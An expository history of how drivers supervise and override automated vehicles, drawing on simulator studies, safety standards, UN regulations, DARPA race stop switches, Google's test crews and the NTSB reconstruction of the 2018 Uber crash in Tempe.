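De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System*, studied a more fully automated car. Twenty people drove a simulator both normally and on an automated highway, where the car controlled itself. On the automated highway, the car either led a platoon, a line of closely spaced cars, or followed another car in it at a gap of one second or a quarter of a second. At one point the system malfunctioned, and the driver had to take over speed control to keep the gap to the car ahead from shrinking to 10 centimetres.

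Only half of the 20 participants took over. Even if they were a random sample of drivers, the true share who would take over could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The result is still poor for a design that relies on the driver in an emergency.

The researchers considered the result evidence of complacency. But participants rated the emergency the riskiest condition, so at least some of them had noticed that something was wrong. A person who had just travelled a quarter of a second behind another car might also have wondered whether 10 centimetres was intended. Some of those who did nothing may therefore have seen the gap close and failed to understand it, or decided to wait. They would have failed at the second or third of the five steps of a rescue rather than the first.

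De Waard and colleagues concluded that drivers who have to reclaim control after a failure should not have a passive role, and that failures should be easy to notice. Bainbridge had also argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the problem until it is beyond control. A later simulator study by de Winter and Stanton supports this. Drivers reacted quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react to an automation failure when their own car was moving slowly.

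### Taking back control on an automated highway

In the 1990s the US government was planning highways with a lane reserved for automated cars travelling in close strings. Drivers would have to take back control when they left the lane, and perhaps where the system could not work properly. The Federal Highway Administration paid for a series of experiments on this in the Iowa Driving Simulator, a Ford saloon on a moving platform inside a dome with the road projected on its walls.

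*Human Factors Aspects of the Transfer of Control* (Bloomfield, Buck and colleagues, 1995) covers the first two experiments, with 36 drivers aged 25 to 34 and 24 aged 65 or over. The automated lane ran at 105, 129 or 153 km/h, while traffic in the other lanes averaged 89 km/h. During automatic driving, the steering wheel was locked and the brake pedal disconnected, so the driver could not override the system by turning the wheel or braking. Sixty seconds before the exit, the driver received a message to take control and leave.

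Drivers took control an average of 10 to 13 seconds after the message, which was not necessarily slow given the time they had. They then stayed in the automated lane to slow down, for about 9 seconds at the lowest speed and 15 seconds at the highest. Even so, drivers from the fastest lane moved over at an average of 110 km/h, about 20 km/h faster than the traffic they were joining. The researchers suggested that people had become used to the high speed.

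In 360 trials, drivers crossed the lane line and then abandoned the lane change 14 times, and had three collisions that the researchers attributed to the manoeuvre. All three happened in the 120 trials at the highest speed, 153 km/h. *Human Factors In The Automated Highway System* (1995), a Federal Highway Administration summary of the work, reports that the same drivers had no collisions in practice trials with identical lane changes, which makes it less likely that the simulator alone caused the problem. But because the collisions happened only at the highest speed, the experiment can't separate the effect of having been driven automatically from the effect of merging from a very fast lane.

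Bloomfield and colleagues excluded three other collisions as products of the experiment. One happened when the projected image jittered, and another probably because the car had no right-hand mirror. In the third, a driver failed to respond to the message. When the experimenter pointed this out, the driver took control immediately, changed lanes at full speed and hit a car. There are good reasons to exclude the first two, but the third is harder to dismiss because a driver on a real road could also miss a message and then react hurriedly.

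A later experiment, reported in the Federal Highway Administration's *The Driver's Response to an Automated Highway System with Reduced Capability* (1996), tested a planned handover in a more difficult place. Sixty drivers travelled at 129 or 153 km/h towards a long left-hand bend where the system could not steer, could not control the speed, or could do neither. A message announced the reduced capability 20 seconds ahead, and a command to take over, with a countdown, followed three seconds before the change.

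When the system kept control of the steering, the car drifted 16 centimetres to the left over the bend. When the driver was steering, it drifted 66 centimetres to the right, or 77 if the driver also controlled the speed. When the driver controlled both, the right side of the car was on average only 10 centimetres from the edge of the 3.7-metre-wide lane by the end of the bend. The researchers advised against the narrower lanes that planners had been considering to save space.

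These drivers had far more warning than someone whose driver assistance misreads a lane line. But their steering was compared with the machine's, not with that of people who had been driving all along, so part of the drift may be how people take a bend at 129 or 153 km/h.

Half of the drivers were free to take control as soon as they heard the first message. Eleven of these 30 drivers waited for the final command at least once, in a total of 35 out of 120 trials. They all took control when it came. An early warning therefore gave drivers time to prepare, but it could not ensure that they took control early.

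### What a simulator can and cannot show

A simulator lets researchers safely present every participant with the same failure at the same point in the drive. They can change one thing, such as the speed or the warning, and compare the results. De Waard and colleagues used a simulator to see who would brake as their car closed to within 10 centimetres of another, a test that would have been too dangerous with real cars.

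Simulator results are much less useful for predicting how often something will happen on real roads. Participants know they can't be hurt, so they may let a dangerous situation continue longer than they would in traffic. They also know they are in an experiment and may expect something to happen, which would make them more alert than an owner on a familiar commute. These two effects work in opposite directions, and a simulator study alone can't show which is larger.

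Another limit is that participants used these systems for only minutes or a few hours, whereas complacency in a private car could develop over months of trouble-free driving. Such short experiments can show that complacency is possible, but probably not how severe it would become.

The simulator can also affect the results. When Bloomfield and colleagues asked how similar the simulator was to driving one's own car, the average answer was 61 on a scale from 0 to 104, only slightly on the "similar" side of the midpoint. In the experiment on the bend, the computer made the cars in front and behind copy the driver's speed, so the gaps stayed the same and slowing down carried no risk of being hit from behind. The researchers recommended that any repeat of the experiment give the other cars their own speeds.

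De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) defended their method in *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'*, which discusses the use of a simulator for this purpose and whether drivers can reclaim control in an unexpected event that the system has not detected. The second question is the important one for a supervised car, and it is also the hardest to study without a simulator.

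### When a better machine makes a less safe pair

Koopman expects people to watch less carefully as a machine improves, and an invented example shows that this can more than cancel the improvement. The older machine makes a dangerous error once every 10 hours, and its supervisor catches 99% of these errors. That leaves one harmful failure every 1,000 hours (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per hour).

The newer machine errs only once every 100 hours, but its supervisor has become less attentive and catches 80% of the errors. Together they have 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 harmful failures per hour, or one every 500 hours. That is twice the rate of the older machine and its supervisor, even though the newer machine errs a tenth as often.

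This reversal happens when the share of missed errors grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. Here the errors fell by a factor of 10, while the missed share rose from 1% to 20%, a factor of 20. For the newer machine, the result depends on the supervisor as follows:

| Errors the supervisor catches | Harmful failures per hour | Compared with the older pair |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | Ten times as safe |
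| 95% | 0.0005 | Twice as safe |
| 90% | 0.001 | Equally safe |
| 80% | 0.002 | Half as safe |
| None | 0.01 | One tenth as safe |

A lower catch rate doesn't always mean that the supervisor is paying less attention. Suppose that an older machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses one. If engineers remove 90 of the errors that the supervisor would have caught, ten remain and the supervisor still misses one. The catch rate falls from 99% to 90%, but the machine and supervisor together are as safe as before. They would be less safe only if the supervisor also missed errors that they would previously have caught, or if the newer machine made errors that were more harmful or harder to notice.

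None of these experiments measured how the share of failures a driver catches changes as a car becomes more reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues came closest, but they compared constant reliability with changing reliability, not high with low. Their work makes the reversal plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Bainbridge expected something similar, and suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

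The reversal also has a limit, because the most a supervisor can miss is every error. If the newer machine made a dangerous error less than once every 1,000 hours, it would be safer even with nobody watching than the older machine with its supervisor, provided that its occupant did not cause new errors by intervening wrongly.

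## How the override entered driver-assistance products and law, 1995 to 2016

RALPH's lane tracking reached commercial lorries as a warning device. A person still drove the lorry, so there was no automated driving to supervise and no need for the research cars' override. Overrides came into production cars through cruise control, safety engineering and the law instead.

### From RALPH to a box on the dashboard

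In the 1990s NHTSA paid Carnegie Mellon University to find ways to stop vehicles running off the road. Such crashes killed about 15,000 people a year in the United States, 41% of all deaths inside vehicles. The university's *Run-Off-Road* states that the project, unlike earlier Navlab work, did not aim at autonomous driving. RALPH's drift warning became one of the project's prototypes, which also warned drivers who were weaving because of drowsiness.

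Carnegie Mellon University's *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Using IVHS Countermeasures* (1996) describes the design of a portable test unit that researchers could fit to a volunteer's own car in under an hour. A single knob let the driver turn the warnings off or make them come earlier. A light beside it was green when the unit was ready to give warnings and red when it was on but could not, for example in a car park with no lane to follow. The light therefore showed the driver some of the unit's limits, a feature the Munich group had wanted in its next car.

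The knob set a threshold for the time to line crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge of its lane. A higher threshold gives the driver more time to respond but produces more false alarms.

By the end of the project, Pomerleau and Jochem were working at AssistWare Technology. *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Using IVHS Countermeasures* (Pomerleau, Jochem and colleagues, 1999) gave manufacturers guidelines for warning systems and excluded any system that steered or braked, even for a moment. Project staff had driven more than 60,000 miles with the equipment, but ordinary drivers had driven only several thousand miles and received no warnings. The guidelines therefore use the word "should" and leave firm requirements to a later field trial.

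AssistWare's product, SafeTrac, was a small box for the dashboard or roof lining. Overdrive, a magazine for truckers, describes it as a lane tracker that the company and Carnegie Mellon developed with sponsorship from the US transport department. Transport Topics' *Lane-Tracking Comes of Age* reports that Mack and Volvo showed lorries fitted with it at a test track in Ohio. The research car and SafeTrac are therefore connected by the same people, university and government funding, but the product kept only the car's lane tracking.

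### Why the carmakers chose assistance

European research split in the mid-1990s, according to Dickmanns's *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade*. Dickmanns estimated that matching a human driver's vision would need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, which no one could expect before about 2010. Nobody had settled who would be liable for an autonomous car's accidents either. The carmakers therefore focused on helping a driver who remained "in charge (and fully responsible!)", while Dickmanns's group continued with a more general vision system.

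The Munich cars had less influence on the early products than one might expect. A company called Odetics developed the audible lane warning that DaimlerChrysler's lorries had from 2000. VaMP and its twin, Daimler-Benz's VITA 2, had used cameras to keep their distance from other vehicles near Paris in 1994. By then, camera systems could judge that distance up to about 80 metres, but they were not reliable enough in all light and weather, and the carmakers chose radar for the first adaptive cruise control.

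Dickmanns names the Mercedes S-Class of 2000 as the first car with such a radar system. Bengler, Dietmayer and colleagues (2014), in *Three Decades of Driver Assistance Systems*, date adaptive cruise control to 1999 and note that the date of first introduction depends on how one defines the function. Daimler is a documented link between the research and the product, but this does not show that the product's override came from VaMP, since drivers had been cancelling ordinary cruise control with the brake pedal for decades.

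### Cruise control with weak brakes

Adaptive cruise control at first worked only above 30 km/h, and its designers gave it only part of the car's braking power. The 2002 edition of ISO 15622, the international standard for these systems, limited automatic braking to an average of 3 metres per second squared, and the limit later rose to 3.5. A driver braking hard reaches about 7 or more.

The braking limit protects people when the radar detects a vehicle that isn't there. One second of braking at the 2002 limit slows the car by 11 km/h, whereas a second of hard braking slows it by 25 km/h. The driver behind has a better chance of coping with the smaller change, and the car's own driver has time to press the accelerator.

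As a result, the system can't deal with every real hazard. From 100 km/h, a car needs about 129 metres to stop when braking at 3 metres per second squared, and about 55 metres at 7. The driver has to notice that the automatic braking isn't enough and brake harder. NHTSA's simulator study tested this with two severe braking events that the cruise control could not handle.

Both pedals work as overrides, much as they do under UN Regulation 171, so the driver can always ask for more braking or speed than the system provides.

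In the early emergency braking systems that Bengler and colleagues describe, by contrast, the car first gives increasingly urgent warnings and brakes by itself only once the driver has not reacted and a collision is no longer avoidable. By then, a wrong decision is less likely, and a human supervisor could no longer prevent the collision.

### Cancelling, pausing and steering together

Lane keeping needs a motor that can turn the steering wheel, so the designers limited that motor as well. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reprints the United Nations rules for lane keeping that took effect in October 2017. The driver must be able to overcome the system's steering with no more than 50 newtons of force at the wheel. For comparison, the same rules allow a car's ordinary steering to need up to 150 newtons in a tight turn at 10 km/h. The system may be designed to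 produce a sideways acceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared, which may increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second.

A dangerous fault is still possible within these limits. If a system on a straight road wrongly steers as hard as they allow, a car in the middle of the 3.5-metre lane used earlier reaches the line in about one second. A supervisor who needs two seconds to react will not have moved by then. A driver already holding the wheel can feel it start to turn and may resist almost at once. The 50-newton limit therefore helps a driver with hands on the wheel much more than one without.

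What happens after an override depends on the design. Some actions cancel the automation. The rules require that the driver be able to switch lane keeping off with a single action, and it must then stay off until the driver deliberately reactivates it. This suits a driver who has lost confidence in the system, but a driver who forgets that the steering assistance is off may let the car drift.

Other overrides only pause the automation, as pressing the accelerator does with cruise control. For automatic lane changes, *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) lets the system stay on standby while the driver steers, provided that the driver has priority. The driver does not have to set everything up again, but the automation may resume before the reason for the override has gone. If someone steers away from the middle of the lane to avoid debris and then relaxes their grip, the car might move back towards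 the debris.

With shared steering, the driver and the motor turn the wheel at the same time and their forces add up. If they push in opposite directions, the wheel follows the stronger force, and there may be no clear moment of takeover. The driver's hands stay occupied, which should help with the problem that de Waard and colleagues found in passive drivers. But drivers can't easily feel how much of the steering is their own, and may learn this only when the motor stops helping in a bend. The United Nations rules reduce this risk. When lane keeping reaches its designed limit and a front tyre starts to cross the line without driver input, the system must warn the driver and keep assisting.

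Remote-controlled parking reverses the usual override, because the car moves only while the driver, standing within six metres, keeps pressing a control. If the driver lets go or walks out of range, or the radio signal fails, the car must stop immediately. The driver doesn't have to notice an error or decide anything for the car to stop. A car can follow this rule at walking pace, where stopping is nearly always safe, but not on a motorway.

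### How an assumed driver lowers the requirement on the machine

Limits on braking and steering make a fault more controllable, which affects how strictly engineers must guard against it. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, was first published in 2011. For each dangerous fault, engineers rate the severity of the possible injuries (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (E0 to E4), and controllability (C0 to C3). A table in the standard converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The mildest combinations need only ordinary quality management.

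If a lane-keeping motor suddenly turns the wheel at 100 km/h on a motorway, the car could hit a lorry or a barrier, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving makes up more than a tenth of an average car's operating time, so the exposure is E4. The result then depends only on what the engineers expect the driver to do.

| Class | Drivers expected to avoid harm | Level for this fault |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically all | None, ordinary quality management |
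| C1 | At least 99% | ASIL B |
| C2 | At least 90% | ASIL C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |

If nothing limits the motor, few drivers could hold the car in its lane, so the fault is C3 and the system has to meet level D. If engineers limit the motor's force so that at least nine drivers in ten can hold the lane, the fault becomes C2 and the system only has to meet level C. The part that enforces the limit still has to meet level D, because the fault would be C3 again if that part failed.

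For random hardware faults, the target is fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours at level D and fewer than 100 at level C. If drivers fail to cope with one in ten of the dangerous failures in level C hardware, fewer than 10 per billion hours cause harm, which matches the level D target. This calculation is not in the standard, but it follows from the risk relation given earlier. If only half of the drivers coped, as in the simulated emergency that de Waard and colleagues studied, the limit would be 50.

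The classification therefore depends on the driver's condition. ISO 26262 assumes a licensed driver who is fit to drive and obeys the law, although engineers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A driver who has gradually stopped checking a reliable system is hard to place in this scheme. They may be rested, sober and licensed but still react too slowly, and the product may have contributed to that.

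European carmakers and suppliers had already developed a broader definition in the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), from the RESPONSE 3 research project. The definition covers normal use, situations at or beyond the system's limits, and failures. ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, so it doesn't apply when a working camera misses a faded line. The code also divides the driver's task into perceiving, choosing and acting.

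The code recommends testing controllability with about 20 ordinary drivers per scenario. If all 20 cope, this shows with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers would. ISO 26262 accepts such a result as support for class C2, although C2 requires at least 90%. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers with no failures, and showing the 99% required for class C1 would take 299. Few manufacturers could afford to test that many drivers in every scenario, so a C1 rating has to rest largely on expert judgement.

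Such tests, like the simulator experiments, usually take place soon after participants first use the system. They can show whether people are strong and quick enough to correct a fault, which limits on force are meant to ensure, but not whether they will become complacent later.

### A driver in control under the Vienna Convention

Many countries base their traffic laws on the *Convention on Road Traffic*, which was agreed in Vienna in 1968 and came into force in 1977. The United States is not a party to it. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must at all times be able to control it. Article 13 adds that the driver must have the vehicle under control in all circumstances.

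These articles became awkward once cars could brake or steer by themselves, because a strict reader could argue that the driver is not in control while the car corrects a skid or brakes before a collision. An amendment that came into force in March 2016 settled the question by adding paragraph 5 bis to Article 8. The paragraph allows systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet the international technical rules for vehicles or can be "overridden or switched off by the driver".

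An override is therefore one of two ways to satisfy the amended convention. A system that complies with the technical rules needs no override under the convention itself, though those rules may require one. The paragraph also covers only the machine, so a working button or pedal is enough. The driver's readiness to use it falls under the driver's other duties, including the duty to minimize activities other than driving.

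Vehicles still needed a driver after the amendment. A later provision, Article 34 bis, treats this requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical rules and national law. The UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) reproduces the article.

### What UN Regulation 79 allowed

UN Regulation 79, in force since 1988, sets the technical rules for steering. UNECE's *Regulation No 79* (2008) gives the version that applied from 2005. Under that version, drivers had to remain in "primary control" and be able to override any steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. The regulation gave no general approval to steering by signals from outside the car, such as roadside beacons, partly because it was unclear who would then be responsible for control.

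The 2005 version also separated continuous automatic steering from corrective steering. Continuous steering had to switch off, with a warning, if the car exceeded 12 km/h (20% above the set limit of 10 km/h). Corrective steering had no speed limit, but could act only for a limited time, to keep the car on its basic path or make it more stable. Lane keeping at motorway speed was therefore allowed only as a series of corrections. RALPH, VaMP and ARGO all steered continuously at such speeds, so production cars that worked the same way would not have met this rule.

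In 2014 a United Nations working group discussed proposals to add lane keeping to the regulation. One of them, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, dealt with how to detect a driver who is probably "no longer in primary control". The override requirement had covered only what the car must let the driver do, not what the driver was actually doing. By 2018 the regulation divided automatic steering into six categories.

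| Category | What the system does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Steers at up to 10 km/h, mainly for parking | Requests it |
| B1 | Helps to keep the car in its lane | Holds the wheel |
| B2 | Keeps the car in its lane for long periods | Switches it on |
| C | Makes a single lane change | Commands it with the indicator |
| D | Signals that a lane change is possible, then makes it | Confirms it |
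| E | Chooses and makes manoeuvres for long periods | Switches it on |

The 2018 text contained requirements only for categories A, B1 and C, so manufacturers could not yet use it to get approval for the other categories. UN Regulation 171 later made it possible to approve driver assistance that goes beyond these limits.

VaMP had worked much like category D near Paris, and like category C on the way to Odense. The regulators need not have copied it, since the indicator is an obvious way for a driver to approve a lane change. Unlike VaMP on the Odense drive, a category C system must detect vehicles approaching from behind, with a range of at least 55 metres. For a car at 100 km/h with another approaching at 130 km/h, the formula in the regulation gives a minimum gap of about 43 metres at the start of the manoeuvre. The system must abandon the lane change if the gap is smaller, or if the driver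 isn't holding the wheel when the manoeuvre is due to start.

Under the 2017 rules for corrective steering, repeated corrections without driver input count as a sign of inattention. If a car has to steer back into its lane twice within three minutes and the driver does not steer during the corrections, the car must sound a warning during the second one. From the third correction on, each warning must last at least 10 seconds longer than the one before.

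Category B1 systems must detect whether the driver is holding the wheel. If the driver lets go, the car must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel within 15 seconds, then turn part of the picture red and sound a warning within 30 seconds of the driver letting go. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds and sound a different alarm for at least five seconds, or until the driver takes the wheel.

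A driver can let go of the wheel for up to a minute before the rules require lane keeping to stop, and a car at 130 km/h travels more than two kilometres in that time. The rules do not require the car to slow down when lane keeping stops, so if the driver has fallen asleep, the car continues with nobody steering it.

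## Trained test drivers and remote stop switches, 2004 to 2018

The overrides of the 1990s all required someone in the driver's seat. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the Grand Challenge, a desert race for vehicles with nobody on board, so people could only stop them from outside.

### Stopping an empty vehicle by radio

An emergency stop is a switch that halts a vehicle regardless of what its software commands. DARPA supplied the radio transmitter and receiver for the stop and oversaw every vehicle on the route (DARPA, 2003). Its *Grand Challenge Rules* did not require teams to develop their own stop or to send a safety vehicle after their robot.

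The officials could send each robot two commands. "Pause" made it brake and wait with its engine running so it could continue later. "Disable" shut it down and ended its run. Pausing was useful when two robots came too close together, and in the 2005 race the officials subtracted the paused time from each robot's total, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*.

An emergency stop should not depend on the software that drives the vehicle, because it must still work if that software crashes. The rules of IGVC, a contest for student-built robots, require the stop to work through hardware and the wireless version to have a range of at least 100 feet (30 metres). Overbot, a Grand Challenge entrant, fitted its vehicle with three stop buttons and a switch for manual driving, which cut power to the magnet the computers used to work the throttle.

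The people with the transmitter had plenty to watch for. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, estimated how often the robots failed. If failures happen at random at an average rate α per mile, the chance of completing a course of x miles is e^(−αx), which gives:

α = −ln(share of robots that finished) ÷ x

In the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, 5 of 23 finalists completed the 132-mile course, which implies about 0.012 failures per mile. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, 6 of 11 completed a 60-mile urban course, which implies about 0.010. Both rates are roughly one failure every 100 miles, whereas American drivers averaged 1.1 million miles between injuries. The comparison is rough because a robot that got stuck also counted as a failure, and a few of the 2007 finishers had some human help.

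A stop command can't prevent a collision if the robot is already too close to the obstacle. If an observer needs two seconds to notice a problem and press the switch, a robot at 25 mph (40 km/h) travels 22 metres in that time. On loose ground that allows braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 16 metres to stop. The observer also has to see the problem, which is why crews followed the robots in chase vehicles.

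The radio link can fail too. Designers can make a vehicle stop whenever it loses the signal, as remote-controlled parking does, but a hill that blocks the radio will then stop a robot that was driving well. Some robots could also stop without any command. In *Team CIMAR's NaviGATOR*, Crane, Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2005 entrant that kept going for a few hundred metres without satellite signals, then stopped until it could determine its position again.

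Stopping was nearly always safe in an empty desert. In traffic, a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind, and an observer with only a stop switch can't steer it out of the way. So the companies that took this technology onto public roads put people back in the driver's seat.

### Google's trained crews

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with two people in each car. According to Templeton, a writer on robot cars, one sat ready to grab the wheel or brake while the other watched the computer systems on a laptop. The driver had orders to take over immediately at any sign of a safety risk, and so sometimes intervened unnecessarily.

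The second person also compared the laptop's picture of the surroundings with the real road, according to Electrek's *It takes four weeks to learn how not to drive*. The crew could therefore spot a perception error before the car acted on it. If a cyclist was missing from the screen, for example, the driver could prepare to brake while the car was still driving normally. The safety driver in VaMP had to detect such errors mostly by watching the road through the windscreen.

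The Jakarta Post's *Googles driverless car drivers ride a career less traveled* (2015) reports that Google's test drivers had spotless driving records and took a three-week training course, while Electrek puts the course at four weeks. Besides the ordinary controls, the drivers had a large red button below the gear lever that switched off self-driving at once, according to *I took a ride in a self driving car*.

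In August 2012, Google announced in *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* that team members would soon use the cars alone "rather than in pairs", for trips such as commuting. The cars had covered more than 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they had done so with two-person crews, so the record was weak evidence about the safety of a car with one person in it.

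### What the cameras recorded

That autumn Google also lent cars to 140 employees from outside the project, according to Fortune's *Google tests self driving cars* (2016). Waymo, the company that Google's project became, describes the trial in *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove to the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the automation. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them.

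Many enjoyed their commute more, but they broke their promise to watch the road. One turned round at 65 mph to look on the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone from. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, later showed reporters videos of people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) dates these recordings to 2013. According to Krafcik, who joined only in 2015, the company gave up its plan for a motorway product that relied on a human to take over a couple of days after the napping incident.

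Waymo gave several reasons for the decision. It had considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but research suggested that drivers were slow to take over even when the car alerted them. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds, long enough to travel about 490 metres at 65 mph. A driver who took over in time might still not understand the traffic well enough to choose the right action. The company also wanted to serve people who can't drive at all.

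The trial is good evidence that ordinary people won't reliably watch the road, even when they have promised to, have been warned and are on camera. If anything, the camera should have made them behave better. But neither Waymo nor Krafcik said how many volunteers stopped paying attention or for how long, and people also use phones in cars without automation. The trial is weaker evidence about cars that let people look away until they get a takeover request, because the volunteers were supposed to supervise constantly. Waymo relied on the studies of reaction times for evidence about those cars.

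Google kept using human supervisors in its tests. Its own prototype cars had safety drivers aboard when they went onto public roads in 2015, according to Urmson (2015), in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*. The company gave up only the idea of relying on customers to take over, and its successor now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

### Delphi's drive across the United States

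In spring 2015, the parts supplier Delphi tested its equipment in an Audi that drove about 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York, 99% of them automatically. The software came from a Carnegie Mellon spin-off, according to the university.

Owens told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Jeffrey J. Owens* (2015) that an engineer always sat behind the wheel on Delphi's coast-to-coast drive and that the team drove only in daylight. The team planned to drive six to eight hours a day while engineers watched the car's performance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Delphi to test drive autonomous car coast to coast* (2015). The engineers had more reason to stay alert than Google's volunteers, who just wanted to get to work, because the purpose of the trip was to find the system's faults.

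Delphi Automotive's *Delphi successfully completes first coast to coast automated drive* states that the company collected the data to improve active safety technology, which helps a driver avoid crashes. Such products were meant to be used with a human driver. The 1% of the journey driven manually, about 34 miles, might have been one long stretch or dozens of sudden takeovers, which would make very different demands on a supervisor.

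### Why disengagement reports are a weak measure

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements each year. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, the reports cover every time a safety driver had to take control quickly because something had failed or the driver suspected a problem. Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) presents the company's figures as one sign of progress.

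In 2016 nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements. Waymo had 124 in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. The other eight together drove less than 5% of the total distance, so they must have averaged at least one disengagement every 14 miles.

A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre, and crews who intervene at the slightest doubt will have more than crews who wait. Waymo's lower disengagement rate therefore does not mean that its cars are hundreds of times safer. The easiest way for a company to improve its rate is to tell its drivers to wait longer, which is the opposite of what a safety driver should do.

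A more basic problem is that the reports count errors that supervisors caught. Suppose two fleets each make 100 dangerous errors. The first fleet's crews catch 99, so it reports 99 disengagements and has one harmful failure. The second fleet's crews catch only 60, so it reports 60 disengagements and has 40 harmful failures. The second fleet would look safer to anyone comparing disengagements alone.

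### The last six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. One operator was in the driver's seat, and Uber's software had been driving for about 19 minutes. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

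| Seconds before impact | Speed, km/h | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 | The software changes this to an unknown object and expects it to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 | It switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and never expects her to enter the car's lane |
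| 2.6 | 72 | It classifies her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one and then one riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | It returns to "unknown", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | It detects a bicycle directly ahead, recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | 69 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
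| 0.02 | 63 | The operator turns the wheel, which ends automatic control |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car recorded no sensor or system failure, so only an outside observer could have caught the error.

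Uber knew that people cross roads in such places. Its operators encountered this routinely, and the company trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. The software could not handle the situation, and Uber depended on the operators to do so.

### Braking that Uber delayed or switched off

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that intensified faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert them when it began.

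Afterwards, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would still avoid the collision. Otherwise, the car only sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe. The operator was supposed to deal with such cases.

The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay, which has attracted much of the attention. With the force building up at the permitted rate, 1.2 seconds of braking would have reduced the speed by only about 13 km/h. The police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate it needs about 21 metres to stop from 70 km/h, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Full braking at that moment might just have stopped the car in time. With a short delay in the brakes, it would have hit Herzberg, but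 much more slowly.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own systems on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test in Britain also found that an ordinary Volvo of this model either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

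After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay and let its own software brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

### Where the operator was looking

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator glanced down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

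The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which Uber's operators recorded events, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her personal phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the NTSB inferred what she was looking at from her gaze and the streaming records.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The four-second figure assumes that the driver saw her when the sensors did, while the car was still leaving a bend. The two-second figure assumes that the driver noticed her only on the straight, where full braking had to begin within 1.9 seconds to avoid her. In that case, a driver who took two seconds to react might still have hit her, though at a much lower speed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely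 have avoided the crash or made it less severe, which seems right.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, even though she spent a third of the trip looking away. The car gave her no useful alert about the error that preceded Herzberg's death.

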